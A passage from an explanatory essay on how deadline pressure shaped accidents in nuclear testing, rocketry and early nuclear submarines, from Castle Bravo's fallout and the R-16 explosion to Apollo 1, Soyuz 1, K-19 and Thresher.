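| Ailinginae | 18 | 90 | 59 | 80 |
| Utirik | 154 | 315 | 78 | 17 |
| Ailuk | About 400 | 315 | Stayed | 13 over a lifetime |

The people on Rongelap received 130 roentgens, or about 1.3 sieverts, roughly a third of a dose that kills half of those exposed. Many felt sick and lost hair, and fallout burned their skin. Their blood counts fell but began to recover in April.

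The dose rate from fallout declines roughly as time to the power of −1.2, so most of the dose comes early. If the fallout reached Rongelap six hours after the explosion, evacuating the island a day sooner would have spared its people only about a quarter of their external dose, while evacuating them beforehand would have spared them all of it.

The task force never evacuated Ailuk's people, although their expected dose was more than three times the 3.9 roentgens it normally allowed its own staff. Two ships were available, and Kunkle and Ristvet estimate that leaving on 4 March would have cut the islanders' doses by a factor of three. They suggest that the commanders may have feared deaths during an evacuation, since the surf had made the one at Utirik dangerous.

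Utirik's people went home in June 1954 and Rongelap's in 1957. Doctors had advised that the Rongelap group receive no more radiation for at least 12 years, but outdoor levels on the island were still about eight times the normal background. The Rongelap community left again in 1985.

Tony de Brum, a Marshallese senator, argued that the exposure had been a deliberate experiment, because a November 1953 planning document listed a study of exposed people. Kunkle and Ristvet found that staff had added the study to the document in April 1954. None of the earlier plans they checked included it, and the task force set it up a week after the explosion. The evidence is against a planned exposure, but the doctors did treat the accident as a research opportunity. The head of the Los Alamos health division wrote that the accident had given "unusually good results on humans".

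### Thyroid disease

The islanders' thyroids received far more radiation than the rest of their bodies because they swallowed radioactive iodine in food and water. The average thyroid dose was about 21 grays on Rongelap and 2.8 on Utirik. By 1985 about a third of Rongelap's people had developed thyroid nodules (benign or cancerous lumps). Among those who had been under ten in 1954, the figure was 63 per cent.

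The first studies of Marshall Islanders exposed to fallout compared them with people from other northern atolls, about 6.3 per cent of whom had thyroid nodules. If fallout had reached those atolls too, the comparison would understate the harm. *Thyroid Neoplasia in Marshall Islanders Exposed to Nuclear Fallout* (Hamilton, van Belle and LoGerfo, 1987) therefore covered people from 14 atolls, including three in the far south. Of the people examined, 2,273 had been living on one of these atolls in March 1954. Hamilton felt each person's thyroid without knowing where they had lived.

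Nodules were generally less common on atolls further from Bikini. The rate ranged from 0.9 to 10.6 per cent on the 12 atolls that researchers had thought unexposed. Hamilton and colleagues used a lower rate for unexposed people, which raised the estimated risk per unit of dose by a third.

The study's weakness, as Kunkle and Ristvet point out, is that it used distance in place of dose. They add that a project supporting Marshallese legal claims paid for the work. Their table of measured fallout shows why using distance matters. Lae and Ujae, south of Bikini, received only about 0.1 roentgens from the whole Castle series, yet about 10 per cent of their people had nodules, the same as on Utirik. Ailuk received about 50 times as much fallout as Lae and had half the rate of nodules. The numbers are small, with only seven cases on Lae, and external radiation is a poor guide to the dose from swallowed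 iodine. Still, something other than Bravo's fallout probably explains part of the pattern. None of this casts doubt on the link at Rongelap, where the rate was several times higher than anywhere else.

The National Cancer Institute estimated that fallout from all the American tests might account for up to 1.6 per cent of cancers among Marshallese people alive between 1948 and 1970. For the 82 people on Rongelap and Ailinginae, the share was 55 per cent, according to the National Security Archive.

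### The Lucky Dragon and compensation

The Japanese tuna boat *Lucky Dragon No. 5* was about 85 miles east of the explosion, outside the Danger Area. Aircraft had searched the wedge of ocean it was in by radar but missed it. White ash fell on its 23 crew, who sailed home without reporting it. The Americans learned about the boat from the press on 16 March. Strauss suggested to the president's press secretary that it was probably a "Red spy ship". Kunkle and Ristvet estimated the crew's doses at between 100 and 500 roentgens, based on the radiation still on board.

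The radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died that September. Japanese doctors blamed radiation, while American doctors, who had an interest in the answer, blamed his treatment, which had included at least 73 transfusions of blood and plasma. Two-thirds of the crew caught hepatitis. Both explanations may be partly right, since he would not have needed treatment without the fallout.

The United States paid Japan $2 million in 1955 without accepting legal liability. Congress gave Rongelap's people $950,000 in 1964. In 1986 the agreement that governs relations between the United States and the Marshall Islands set up a $150 million fund for the islands as a full settlement. A tribunal created under the agreement later awarded more than $2 billion, most of which the fund could not pay.

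### What programme pressure explains

The misjudgement of lithium-7 came from a gap in knowledge, and there is no sign that a slower schedule would have closed it before a full-scale test. The error about the cloud is harder to excuse. The failure to find debris after Mike was weak evidence that the debris was harmless, because much of it could have fallen unseen into the ocean.

Pressure for data made the fallout worse. Dropping the bomb from an aircraft would have greatly reduced the fallout, and firing it on a barge in the lagoon would probably have reduced it too. But the scientists wanted measurements that required pipes thousands of feet long, so they built the device on the reef. The schedule had a smaller effect, which was to delay the test. Everything was ready by 27 February, and the winds were somewhat better on that day and the next, but Clarkson's orders forbade firing before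 1 March. Bravo still went ahead on one of the two best days in March, so the commanders do not seem to have ignored bad weather to meet a deadline.

Planners chose not to evacuate anyone before the Castle tests. Before Mike, the task force had taken the people of the nearest inhabited atoll aboard a ship for three days. For Castle, a 1953 policy paper called for "every effort" to avoid evacuations, because the fears about Mike had seemed exaggerated and the armed services' budgets had been cut. The Navy's Pacific command also thought that moving people in advance was politically undesirable. None of these reasons was a deadline, although the race with the Soviet Union explains why several enormous tests were scheduled for one spring. With long waits for good weather between shots, evacuation would have kept the islanders away for months.

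The planners knew they were risking other people's safety. In 1953 Thomas Shipman, who ran the Los Alamos health division, wrote that there could "never be any positive assurance" that fallout would miss inhabited islands. That December Clarkson warned the Pacific command of a remote possibility that fallout would reach them. The command still declined to keep ships on standby for an evacuation.

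## Fixed launch and test dates in the space race

Before the Castle Bravo test, planners moved their own ships back but left the islanders where they were. In the missile and space programmes, the people in most danger were usually the programmes' own soldiers, engineers and crews, who worked beside the rocket. A manager could order them away or stop the work, but a launch date could make that order hard to give.

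### The R-16 missile

The Soviet Union's first intercontinental missile, the R-7, took more than 20 hours to prepare for launch, which was far too slow to answer a sudden attack. Its successor, the R-16, used propellants that stay liquid at ordinary temperatures, so crews could keep it closer to readiness. The fuel was a form of hydrazine, and the oxidiser contained nitrogen tetroxide. The two ignite on contact, which makes an engine easy to start, but they are also poisonous and corrosive.

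Marshal Mitrofan Nedelin, who commanded the Soviet missile forces, chaired the launch commission. He and Mikhail Yangel, who designed the missile, wanted to launch it before the anniversary of the Revolution on 7 November 1960. The original plan had put the first launch in July 1961, according to a memoir by the rocket designer Boris Chertok, a source for Smithsonian magazine's *The Nedelin Disaster*.

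The first R-16 reached the test range at Tyuratam, now called Baikonur, on 26 September with many technical problems unsolved. On 23 October the launch crew filled it with propellant. Everyone without a task was supposed to leave the pad, but Nedelin, Yangel and about 150 others stayed. RussianSpaceWeb's *Nedelin's disaster* explains that Konstantin Gerchik, the general in charge of the range, could not enforce the rules against Nedelin, his superior. Fuel began to leak at more than 140 drops a minute. The managers judged this acceptable and told a chemical unit to contain it.

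Membranes in the pipes kept the propellants away from the engines until small explosive charges broke them shortly before launch. At about 6 p.m. the crew sent a command to break the second stage's oxidiser membranes, but a fault in the control panel caused it to break the first stage's fuel membranes instead. Minutes later, charges on the valves of a first-stage engine went off by themselves, and a power distribution unit failed. The crew had no instrument to show which membranes had broken. Engineers instead stood in the dark tail of the rocket and listened, according to a Baikonur veteran's account from the Kyiv Polytechnic Institute.

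With fuel in the pipes, the missile could stand for only a day or two before the seals failed. The managers could drain it and send it back to the factory, but preparing a second missile would take at least a month. Or they could repair it on the pad, with more than 120 tons of propellant on board, and launch the next evening. Gerchik recalled that his staff proposed draining it and that the managers refused. By some accounts Nedelin shouted that nobody would have time for such things in a nuclear war. The range had no procedure for draining an R-16, which suggests that the missile had been brought to the pad too early.

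### How the second stage lit

A device called a sequencer switched on the rocket's systems in a fixed order during flight. The crew had left it in its end position after tests, so it had to return to zero before launch. On the way back, it passed through the setting that started the second-stage engine. The usual protections would have kept this from having any effect, but they were not in place.

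| Protection | What had happened to it by 6.45 p.m. on 24 October |
|---|---|
| Onboard batteries switched off | The crew had switched them on early, reportedly because of the cold |
| Membranes between the propellants and the second-stage engine | Engineers had broken them about an hour before |
| Electrical locks on the engine | The crew had removed them during earlier steps |
| People at a safe distance | About 250 were still around the rocket |

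The commission had decided that afternoon to reset the sequencer half an hour before launch, but overlooked that the batteries would be on by then. Engineers were also running several tests at once to save time. When someone in the command bunker moved the sequencer to zero, the second-stage engine fired into the full fuel tank beneath it.

The commission's members were supposed to watch from a station 800 metres away. But when the crew announced another 30-minute delay, Nedelin had himself driven to the pad to find out why. Eyewitnesses said that the Kremlin had telephoned him at least twice that day to ask when the missile would fly. He sat on a chair within 20 metres of the rocket, and his subordinates followed him there. Evgeny Ostashev, who worked on a different missile, had come only to get Nedelin's signature. Nedelin and Ostashev both died. Gerchik, who was standing beside the missile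 to check the leak, survived with severe burns. Yangel survived because he had gone away to smoke with colleagues, two of whom hoped to talk him into another postponement.

Nobody is certain how many people died. The official list gave 74 dead and 49 injured. Sixteen of the injured died later, and searchers found two more bodies outside the pad, bringing the total to 92. The Kyiv account cites other sources that put the number at 126 or more, and The Space Review gives a range of 60 to 150.

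Leonid Brezhnev, then the Soviet head of state, led the investigation. His commission blamed the design of the control system and said the fire would not have happened if the crew had reset the sequencer before switching on the batteries. It also found that the managers were overconfident. The faulty design might have caused an accident even without a deadline, but the deadline best explains why so many people were beside a fuelled and damaged rocket.

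The managers were willing to postpone the launch by a day but not by a month. If Chertok's date is right, a month's delay would still have left the missile more than half a year ahead of its original plan. The accident caused a delay of more than three months, since the next R-16 did not fly until 2 February 1961.

### Oxygen in the cabin

Seven weeks after that flight, Valentin Bondarenko, a 24-year-old trainee cosmonaut, was living in a sealed test chamber with extra oxygen. He threw away a piece of cotton, which caught fire on an electric heater and set his woollen clothes alight. Moon Hoax Debunked's *Valentin Bondarenko* (2017) reports that it took half an hour to open the door, and he died 16 hours later. The chamber held pure oxygen according to that account and about 60 per cent oxygen according to others. Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space about three weeks later, but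 these accounts do not link the fire to his launch date. According to Oberg's *Uncovering Soviet Disasters* (1988), the Soviet press did not mention Bondarenko until 1986.

More oxygen makes materials catch fire more easily and burn faster. NASA still used pure oxygen in its spacecraft because a one-gas system weighs less than a two-gas system. In orbit the cabin pressure was about 5 pounds per square inch. This gave the cabin about 1.6 times as much oxygen as sea-level air, in which oxygen supplies about 3.1 of the 14.7 pounds per square inch.

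On the launch pad, the pressure inside the cabin had to be slightly higher than outside, partly to check for leaks. NASA used pure oxygen for this too, at 16.7 pounds per square inch, which is about 5.4 times as much oxygen as in ordinary air.

### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Virgil Grissom, Edward White and Roger Chaffee were inside their spacecraft at Cape Kennedy, rehearsing the countdown for the first crewed Apollo flight, due the next month. The rocket beneath them held no fuel. At 6.31 p.m., after a long delay caused by poor radio communications, one of them reported a fire. The times here come from NASA's own investigation, the *Report of the Apollo 204 Review Board*, and from the Senate's later inquiry.

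| Time after the first report | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 seconds | The cabin wall burst |
| 25 seconds | The air in the cabin had become lethal |
| About 1 minute | Technicians began trying to remove the hatches |
| About 5 minutes | All three hatches were open |
| About 9 minutes | The first firemen arrived |
| About 12 minutes | The first doctors arrived |

The three men died from breathing toxic gases. The Board never identified what started the fire but thought it was most probably an electrical arc in wiring near the floor, to Grissom's left. The flames spread along strips of Velcro and along nylon nets that stopped loose objects from falling into the equipment. Burning drops of molten nylon carried the fire further.

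The crew could not open the inner hatch because it opened inwards and the pressure in the cabin held it shut. Each extra pound per square inch put 144 pounds of force on every square foot of the hatch, and the cabin burst only when the pressure inside was about 13 pounds per square inch higher than outside. Even without that pressure, the crew would have needed at least 90 seconds to get out, more than three times as long as they had. NASA had considered a quick-opening hatch, like those on its earlier spacecraft, but had judged accidental opening in space to be the greater danger.

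### Why nobody called the test hazardous

NASA routinely classed a test as hazardous if it involved a fuelled rocket, self-igniting propellants, very cold liquids, high-pressure tanks, live explosives or an altitude chamber. The Apollo 1 rehearsal involved none of these, so no fire, rescue or medical team stood by. The crew had asked to practise their emergency exit at the end of this test because the next rehearsal, with a fuelled rocket, was classed as hazardous.

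The same spacecraft had already spent more than six hours filled with high-pressure oxygen in an altitude chamber without a fire. NASA had also used pure oxygen in its two earlier programmes, Mercury and Gemini. The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) blames these successes for overconfidence. NASA officials told the committee they thought they had removed everything that could start a fire. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later used the term normalization of deviance for a similar process, in which people come to accept a known departure from the rules because it has not yet caused harm.

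NASA had received warnings about fire in pure oxygen. In 1964 Emmanuel Roth, in a study for the agency, wrote that most fabrics would burn violently in it, including some that manufacturers called flameproof. The same year Frank Hendel, a scientist at North American Aviation, which was building the Apollo spacecraft, wrote that the danger was "especially great on the launching pad" and that nobody knew how to fight such a fire. Kurt Debus, who directed the launch centre, told Congress that his staff had considered a fire but had no idea how fast it would spread.

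The managers at Tyuratam could see the R-16's leak and knew what the propellants could do, whereas the people running the test at Cape Kennedy did not apply the available information to the cabin they were testing.

### Did the Moon deadline cause the fire?

In May 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. Senator William Fulbright blamed the Apollo 1 fire on this "inflexible, but meaningless, goal", and *The New York Times* took a similar view, according to American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport*, a chapter of launch-centre history.

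There is good evidence of hurried work. The spacecraft arrived at the launch centre in August 1966 with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and engineers issued 623 more after delivery. Crews worked on it around the clock, stopping only for Christmas and New Year's Day. On the evening before the test, managers issued 209 pages of revisions to the test procedure. NASA's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations* notes that the late revisions left staff too little time to learn the procedure, but concludes that they did not contribute to the accident.

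The contractor's problems had begun earlier. In late 1965 General Samuel Phillips, who directed the Apollo programme, sent a team to examine North American Aviation because it was behind schedule and over budget. NASA's *Phillips Report* (1965) describes key dates that had slipped by more than a year, poor workmanship, and spacecraft that left the factory with thousands of hours of work still to do. It also criticises an "alarming trend of crisis operation", in which staff neglected future tasks to deal with the day's emergencies. The team thought the division responsible had too many people, in too many layers.

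Thomas Baron, a quality inspector at North American, complained about similar problems in December 1966 and wrote a 57-page report. The company dismissed him in early January. His head of quality control said most of the faults he listed were real, though the launch centre's historians judged that none was serious enough to cause the fire.

Kennedy's deadline for a Moon landing does not explain why NASA used pure oxygen in its spacecraft, because Alan Shepard, the first American in space, had flown with it three weeks before Kennedy set the goal. The launch date for Apollo 1 was not fixed. NASA revised the schedule twice in late 1966, and in early January 1967 the crew was six days ahead of the latest version.

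The deadline probably delayed improvements that NASA already knew about. Astronauts had asked for a better hatch, mainly to make spacewalks easier, and NASA planned to put it in later spacecraft. In November 1967 James Webb, NASA's administrator, told senators that the redesigned capsule included changes that his staff had known about before the fire but could not have made "without major change in the whole schedule". One example he gave was removing flammable materials. This is the best evidence that the schedule made the fire deadlier, although Webb was speaking after the fire and did not say which materials he meant.

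### Would knowing about Bondarenko have helped?

If the Soviet Union had announced Bondarenko's death in 1961, NASA might have thought harder about using oxygen in ground tests. The cosmonaut Alexei Leonov suggested that the CIA must have found out and told NASA, and that NASA ignored the warning. Charles, in *Could the CIA have prevented the Apollo 1 fire?*, doubts that the news would have made a difference, because American laboratories had given NASA enough warnings.

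He counts at least seven earlier fires in American test facilities. Three happened during uncrewed tests of Apollo life-support equipment, and at least one of those tests used pure oxygen at the cabin's planned pressure in orbit. The other four injured or killed people in Air Force and Navy chambers. The worst killed two Navy divers in early 1965. Others kept taking the same risk after the Apollo fire, and two Air Force technicians died in an oxygen chamber four days later.

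Charles adds that NASA was slow to learn from Soviet accidents that it did know about. Three cosmonauts without pressure suits died in 1971 when their capsule lost its air on the way home. The Soviet Union gave suits to later crews, but Space Shuttle crews began to wear them at launch and landing only after the *Challenger* disaster in 1986.

His conclusion is probably right, though the American fires did not match the Apollo test as closely as Bondarenko's did. Bondarenko was alone in a sealed chamber during a routine ground exercise, and his rescuers could not open the door in time. Knowing this might have led someone to ask how long the Apollo hatch would take to open. But NASA did not need foreign news to find out how fast the cabin would burn, which was the more important question. After the accident, investigators set fire to a full-scale model of the cabin, and it burned much as the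 real one had.

### Soyuz 1

Three months after the Apollo fire, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in the Soyuz, a new spacecraft that had failed in all three uncrewed attempts. The country had not sent anyone into space since March 1965.

| Uncrewed attempt | What went wrong |
|---|---|
| Kosmos-133, November 1966 | Its steering system failed in orbit, and it destroyed itself on the way down because it was off course |
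| Launch attempt, December 1966 | The rocket failed to lift off, and then the escape system fired unexpectedly and set it alight |
| Kosmos-140, February 1967 | The heat shield burned through during the return, and the cabin lost its air |

According to RussianSpaceWeb's *Kosmos-140*, the last of these would have been close to a success without the hole in its heat shield. But Soyuz crews at that time wore clothes like tracksuits instead of pressure suits, so a similar hole would have killed them.

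The plan for April was for Komarov to go up first and for three more cosmonauts to follow a day later in Soyuz 2. The ships would dock, and two of the Soyuz 2 crew would cross to Komarov's ship in spacesuits. Party leaders reportedly pressed the chief designer, Vasily Mishin, to go ahead. That year was the fiftieth anniversary of the Revolution, and Komarov dedicated his flight to it.

On the day before the launch, according to The Space Review, engineers told the crews that once Soyuz 1 was in orbit, they would postpone or cancel Soyuz 2 only if the rendezvous system failed or Soyuz 1's solar panels supplied too little charge. Nikolai Kamanin, who was in charge of cosmonaut training, was more cautious and told Komarov to put safety first and abandon the docking if anything went wrong. That night the launch commission met for 45 minutes and recommended going ahead.

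After the launch on 23 April, one of the two solar panels failed to open, which cut the ship's power by half. Gas from the steering thrusters also interfered with the sensors used to orient the ship. The controllers cancelled Soyuz 2 and ordered Komarov home.

Komarov lined the ship up correctly, and the braking engine worked. A small parachute opened and slowed the capsule to about 40 metres a second (144 km/h), but it failed to pull the main parachute out of its container. The reserve opened automatically but tangled with the small parachute, and he died when the capsule hit the ground.

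The investigating commission concluded that the small parachute had not pulled hard enough to get the main one out, according to The Space Review. Historians still disagree about why. BBVA OpenMind cites James Oberg's explanation that workers had packed the parachute too tightly, and an unofficial suggestion, reported by the historian Asif Siddiqi, that workers had made an error in finishing the container. Soyuz 2's parachute would almost certainly have failed as well, so the broken solar panel probably saved three lives.

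### The story of the 203 faults

The best-known version of Komarov's death comes from *Starman*, a biography of Gagarin by Jamie Doran and Piers Bizony, and spread widely in 2011 through an American radio network's website. In this version, engineers found 203 faults in Komarov's ship before the launch, and Gagarin put them in a memo that officials suppressed. Komarov is said to have known he would die but refused to withdraw because Gagarin, his backup, would have taken his place, and to have cursed his superiors by radio as he fell.

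The evidence for it is weak. The book's new claims all come from one man, a former KGB officer named Venyamin Russayev, and historians do not know who he was, according to Live Science's *New Account of a Russian Cosmonaut's Death Rife with Errors*. The authors may never have met him, Gizmodo reports. Siddiqi also pointed out that the plan for the docking mission dated from 1965, so Brezhnev did not invent it. The flight transcripts show that Komarov stayed calm and spoke clearly throughout, and talked only to the people he was supposed to contact, according to The Space Review.

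None of this justifies the launch, because the transcripts and Russian sources also show that the Soyuz was not ready to carry anyone. Officials could tell this from the results of the three uncrewed attempts, without a secret memo.

A list of known faults might not have saved Komarov, though, because nobody seems to have known about the parachute fault that killed him. The parachute on the uncrewed Kosmos-140 had opened. Another uncrewed flight could have saved him by exposing the fault, because the parachute on Soyuz 1 would have failed in the same way with nobody aboard. The pressure to fly a crew that spring therefore explains Komarov's death better than the Moon deadline explains the Apollo fire.

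### After the accidents

| | R-16 | Apollo 1 | Soyuz 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who investigated | Party, government and military officials under Brezhnev | A board appointed by NASA, then committees of both houses of Congress | A government commission |
| Main changes | More tests of the control system and a new order of launch steps | Far fewer flammable materials, a quick-opening hatch, rescue teams at oxygen tests | Changes to the parachute container and more uncrewed flights |
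| Next flight | February 1961, after three months | First crewed flight in October 1968, after 20 months | Next crewed flight in October 1968, after 18 months |

Brezhnev told the staff at Tyuratam that his commission would punish nobody because the guilty, many of them dead, had already been punished. The commission wanted the pad repaired within 10 to 15 days and testing resumed in November, so the launch crews were soon under pressure again. The R-16 entered service in October 1961.

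NASA's redesign took much longer. NASA began to class every test in pure oxygen as hazardous and set up a flight safety office separate from the programme's managers. It fitted a new hatch that opened outwards in seconds and, on the pad, replaced the cabin's pure oxygen with a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen. In 1968 the Senate committee reported that Apollo's estimated cost had risen by $472 million, or about 2 per cent, since 1966, mostly because of the longer launch schedule. Apollo 11 still landed on the Moon in July 1969, five months before the deadline. The deadline had left enough time to make the cabin safer, although NASA might not have known that in 1966.

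Six of the Apollo board's eight members worked for NASA, and reporters doubted they would tell the full story. The board nevertheless blamed both NASA and North American and called the test conditions "extremely hazardous". It said less about how the programme had got into that state. The senators learned of the Phillips review from the press and got a copy from an unofficial source after NASA failed to provide one.

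In February 1967, when Senator Walter Mondale first asked about Phillips's review, NASA officials said they knew of no such report. By May they were describing it to the committee as "an extraordinary effort". NASA and the committee both concluded that the problems described in the review had not caused the fire. Senators Edward Brooke and Charles Percy were less sure, because North American had been building the Apollo 1 spacecraft when Phillips's team visited the factory.

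The committee still defended the Moon deadline, arguing that without a date the programme would take ever more time and money. Brooke and Percy agreed that a date was useful but wrote that postponing the landing until the 1970s for safety would not be a disaster.

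## Unfinished ships in the early Soviet nuclear submarine fleet

A shipyard can meet its deadline by handing over an unfinished ship, whereas a rocket with a known fault can only launch or wait.

Builders launch a submarine's hull, fit out the inside, test each system and then take the ship to sea for trials. Testing comes last, so if the delivery date is fixed, every earlier delay leaves less time for it. The yard can then shorten the tests, promise to fix faults later, or leave out equipment. Emergency systems are the easiest to leave out because the ship can run without them until something breaks. The ship then counts as delivered under the plan, and the crew find the faults at sea.

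### Building K-19

The Soviet Union ordered K-19, its first nuclear-powered submarine with ballistic missiles, in October 1957. *The Widowmaker*, a declassified US National Security Agency history in *Cryptologic Almanac*, treats K-19's class as a stopgap until the Soviet navy could match Polaris, the American submarine-launched missile programme. K-19 carried three missiles with a range of 300 nautical miles and had to surface to launch them.

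Workers laid the keel of the submarine K-19 at Severodvinsk, on the White Sea, on 17 October 1958. Ten civilians died during its construction. A fire killed two, and glue fumes killed six women who were lining a water tank with rubber. A missile-tube cover crushed an electrician, and an engineer fell between two compartments.

In January 1960 operators mishandled a reactor during a change of watch and bent a control rod, which absorbs neutrons to regulate the chain reaction. The yard had to take the reactor apart to repair it. Another mistake during start-up tests may have done more lasting damage. Ølgaard (1996) reports in *Accidents in Nuclear Ships* that the gauges failed during a pressure test and that one reactor's cooling pipes reached about 400 atmospheres, twice their design pressure. The captain in charge did not tell his superiors, so nobody repaired the pipes.

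In the summer and autumn of 1960, K-19 covered more than 17,000 kilometres in sea trials. Most of the hull's rubber coating came off after a full-power run. During a dive to 300 metres, water entered the reactor compartment because workers had not replaced a gasket. The trials ended on 8 November, and the navy accepted the ship on 12 November, just after the anniversary of the Revolution, a common Soviet target date. The following month a main coolant pump failed, and specialists from the yard spent about a week repairing the damage at sea. In February 1961 one of the reactors lost pressure, and nobody explained why.

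The emergency cooling system is better evidence that the yard rushed K-19 than the construction time is. The system should have supplied water to a reactor that had lost its coolant. According to some of Ølgaard's sources, the yard left it out because installing it would have delayed completion and because the navy wanted experience with the new type of ship. According to another source, the system was installed but did not work, which would point to poor testing instead. The construction time alone does not show that the yard rushed, because K-19 took 25 months from keel-laying to commissioning and the American attack submarine *Scorpion*, begun two months earlier, took 23.

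The navy had a warning a month before it accepted K-19. On 13 October 1960, the attack submarine K-8, which had the same model of reactor as K-19, suffered a serious leak in a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor makes steam for the turbines. The crew had to improvise an emergency water supply to keep the fuel cool.

### The accident of 4 July 1961

K-19 was underwater during an exercise in the North Atlantic when one of its two reactors began to lose pressure at about four in the morning. The water in the reactor was at around 300°C, and only a pressure of 200 atmospheres kept it from boiling. A pipe in the system that maintained this pressure had cracked. Ølgaard writes that the captain, Nikolai Zateyev, did not react to the first report and kept going at full speed. The pressure then fell almost to atmospheric pressure, and the water boiled.

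The control rods dropped automatically and stopped the chain reaction, but the fission products in the fuel kept producing heat as they decayed. This heat is 6 or 7 per cent of a reactor's previous power just after shutdown and still about 0.5 per cent a day later. K-19's 70-megawatt reactor produced about 4.5 megawatts at first, enough to boil away a ton of water every eight minutes. Heat from the waste tank that exploded at Mayak would have taken eight hours to boil away the same amount. With no emergency cooling, K-19's fuel heated to about 800°C.

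Zateyev ordered his engineers to build a cooling system. They took piping from other equipment, including the weapons systems, and welded it to an air vent on the reactor to pump in drinking water. Teams of three worked beside the reactor for five to ten minutes at a time, wearing raincoats and gas masks. The water brought the temperature down.

Eight men died within three weeks, after receiving doses of 7.5 to 54 sieverts, all well above the dose that kills half of those exposed. The Cryptologic Almanac gives a radiation level of about 5 roentgens an hour, but that cannot be the level near the reactor, because even the least exposed of the eight would have needed six days there to receive his dose. Other accounts report 22 deaths within two years, or 30 in all, out of a crew of 139. These figures are harder to check, partly because doctors recorded the survivors' illness as a nervous disorder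 to keep the accident secret.

K-19's long-range radio was not working, so Zateyev headed for Soviet diesel submarines he knew were nearby. Those boats took off the crew, and the navy towed K-19 home. The yard cut out the reactor compartment and fitted a new one, and in 1965 the navy dumped the old one in the Kara Sea with fuel in both reactors. Mount, Sheaffer and Abbott cite a Russian commission's finding that the Soviet Union dumped 16 naval reactors there, from seven submarines and the icebreaker *Lenin*, all after accidents.

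Accounts disagree about why the pipe cracked. The official explanation was that a welder left it uncovered during construction and a drop of molten metal fell on it. Others blame the failed pressure test. The Cryptologic Almanac also cites a design fault, since nobody could reach the pipe to repair it. Both explanations of the crack place the fault at the shipyard, but bad welding also happens in yards that are not in a hurry. Haste is more directly connected to the deaths, because the eight men died building a substitute for equipment the ship should have had.

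### Other reactor accidents

Like K-19, the early attack submarines K-3, K-5 and K-14 had faulty reactors, and the yards replaced their reactor compartments. K-3 was the first Soviet nuclear submarine, and Ølgaard says its original compartment was not good enough.

The table covers the best-documented reactor accidents on Soviet nuclear submarines up to 1985. Yard work here means building, repairing or testing a ship in harbour.

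| Submarine and date | What happened | Deaths | Main source of the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| K-8, October 1960 | A steam generator leaked, and the valves meant to isolate it failed | 1, two years later | Design or construction |
| K-19, July 1961 | A coolant pipe cracked, and no emergency cooling worked | 8 within three weeks; later deaths disputed | Construction, made worse by design |
| K-11, February 1965 | Workers lifted the reactor lid too high, with the control rods attached | Probably none; 7 injured | Operation (refuelling) |
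| K-27, May 1968 | Solid particles blocked the liquid-metal coolant | 5 or 9 | Design and operation |
| K-140, August 1968 | Wrongly wired control rods moved out instead of in | None | Yard work |
| K-320, January 1970 | Fast-flowing water lifted loosely fixed temporary control rods | Unknown | Construction |
| K-116, July 1979 | An operator switched off the coolant pumps by mistake, and the emergency cooling failed | None | Operation and design |
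| K-222, September 1980 | Yard staff switched on the control-rod drives while the instruments were off | None | Yard work |
| K-431, August 1985 | Workers lifted the reactor lid too high, with the control rods attached | 10 | Operation (refuelling) |

K-27 is the other case in which the record shows urgency overriding a known precaution. Its reactors used molten lead and bismuth as coolant instead of water. Steam leaking into the metal formed solid oxides, which could block the channels around the fuel. *The fatal meltdown at sea aboard the lead-bismuth cooled Soviet submarine K-27* (Touran, 2024) explains that engineers did not yet understand how pure the coolant had to be. But the reactor's designer had required regular cleaning, and a cleaning was due in May 1968. The navy ordered K-27 to join an exercise first, over the protests of the ship's senior officers. On 24 May, during a run at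 full power, the flow through part of one reactor stopped and at least a fifth of its fuel elements were damaged. Ølgaard gives five deaths, one of them a man who suffocated in his gas mask, and mentions a later Russian figure of nine. Johnston's Archive's *Database of radiological incidents and related events* also lists nine deaths, along with 83 injuries.

The refuelling accidents look less like the result of a deadline. To refuel these early reactors, workers lifted off the lid with a crane. If they put it back slightly crooked, they had to lift it again, this time with the control rods attached. A beam above the lid was supposed to stop the crane before the rods came out far enough to start a chain reaction. On K-11, workers set the beam too high and started one. By one account, they misunderstood what had gone wrong, tried again a few days later and set off a second chain reaction.

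Twenty years later, at Chazhma Bay near Vladivostok, workers refuelling K-431 made the same mistake. The steam explosion killed ten people, wrecked the compartments on either side and threw a fuel element at least 70 metres. It released about 7 million curies, most of which decayed quickly because the fuel was new. None of these accounts mentions pressure to finish. The design of newer submarines made this accident impossible, but the old ones were still in service in 1985.

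### Were the early ships worse?

Reistad and Ølgaard (2006), in *Inventory and Source Term Evaluation of Russian Nuclear Power Plants*, list 110 accidents and smaller incidents on Soviet and Russian nuclear ships, nearly all of them submarines. First-generation submarines had 82, the second generation 14 and the third three. Reistad and Ølgaard suggest that the navy may at first have put rapid growth ahead of safety, and that its early reactors had too little testing. Soviet submarines usually had two reactors, while American ones had one, probably because the Soviet designers expected failures. K-19 used its second reactor to reach other submarines after the first failed.

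Rushed construction cannot explain the whole pattern of accidents. Accidents per ship in the first generation fell at first, then rose again after 10 to 15 years, when wear was a more likely cause than building faults. The later ships also had better designs and more experienced crews.

Fires and explosions killed 326 of the 415 people who died in the listed accidents. Reactor accidents killed at most 35, and that figure seems to include the seven men on K-11 whom Reistad and Ølgaard elsewhere describe as injured. A fire on K-3 killed 39 men in 1967, and K-8 sank in 1970 after two fires, with 52 dead. In 1972 hydraulic oil leaked onto a hot filter aboard K-19 and started a fire that killed 30. Twelve men survived, cut off in a stern compartment for more than three weeks.

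### USS *Thresher* and SUBSAFE

The US Navy was in the same race and also lost ships. *Thresher*, the first of a new class of attack submarine, went to sea on 9 April 1963 after a nine-month overhaul. The next morning it began a dive to its maximum test depth, about 400 metres, where the water pressure is about 40 times atmospheric pressure. At 9.13 the crew reported "minor difficulties" and said they were trying to surface. Minutes later the hull collapsed, killing all 129 people aboard.

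The Navy concluded that a seawater pipe had probably burst in the engine room, and that the water had shorted the electrical equipment and the ship had lost power. The crew tried to force water out of the ballast tanks with compressed air, which should have made the ship light enough to rise. But air cools as it expands, and ice probably blocked the strainers in the air lines. The suspected weak points were brazed pipe joints, in which a softer metal bonds the parts together. Ultrasonic tests had found possible faults in about 14 per cent of the joints examined, and the Navy had judged most of these not serious enough to repair.

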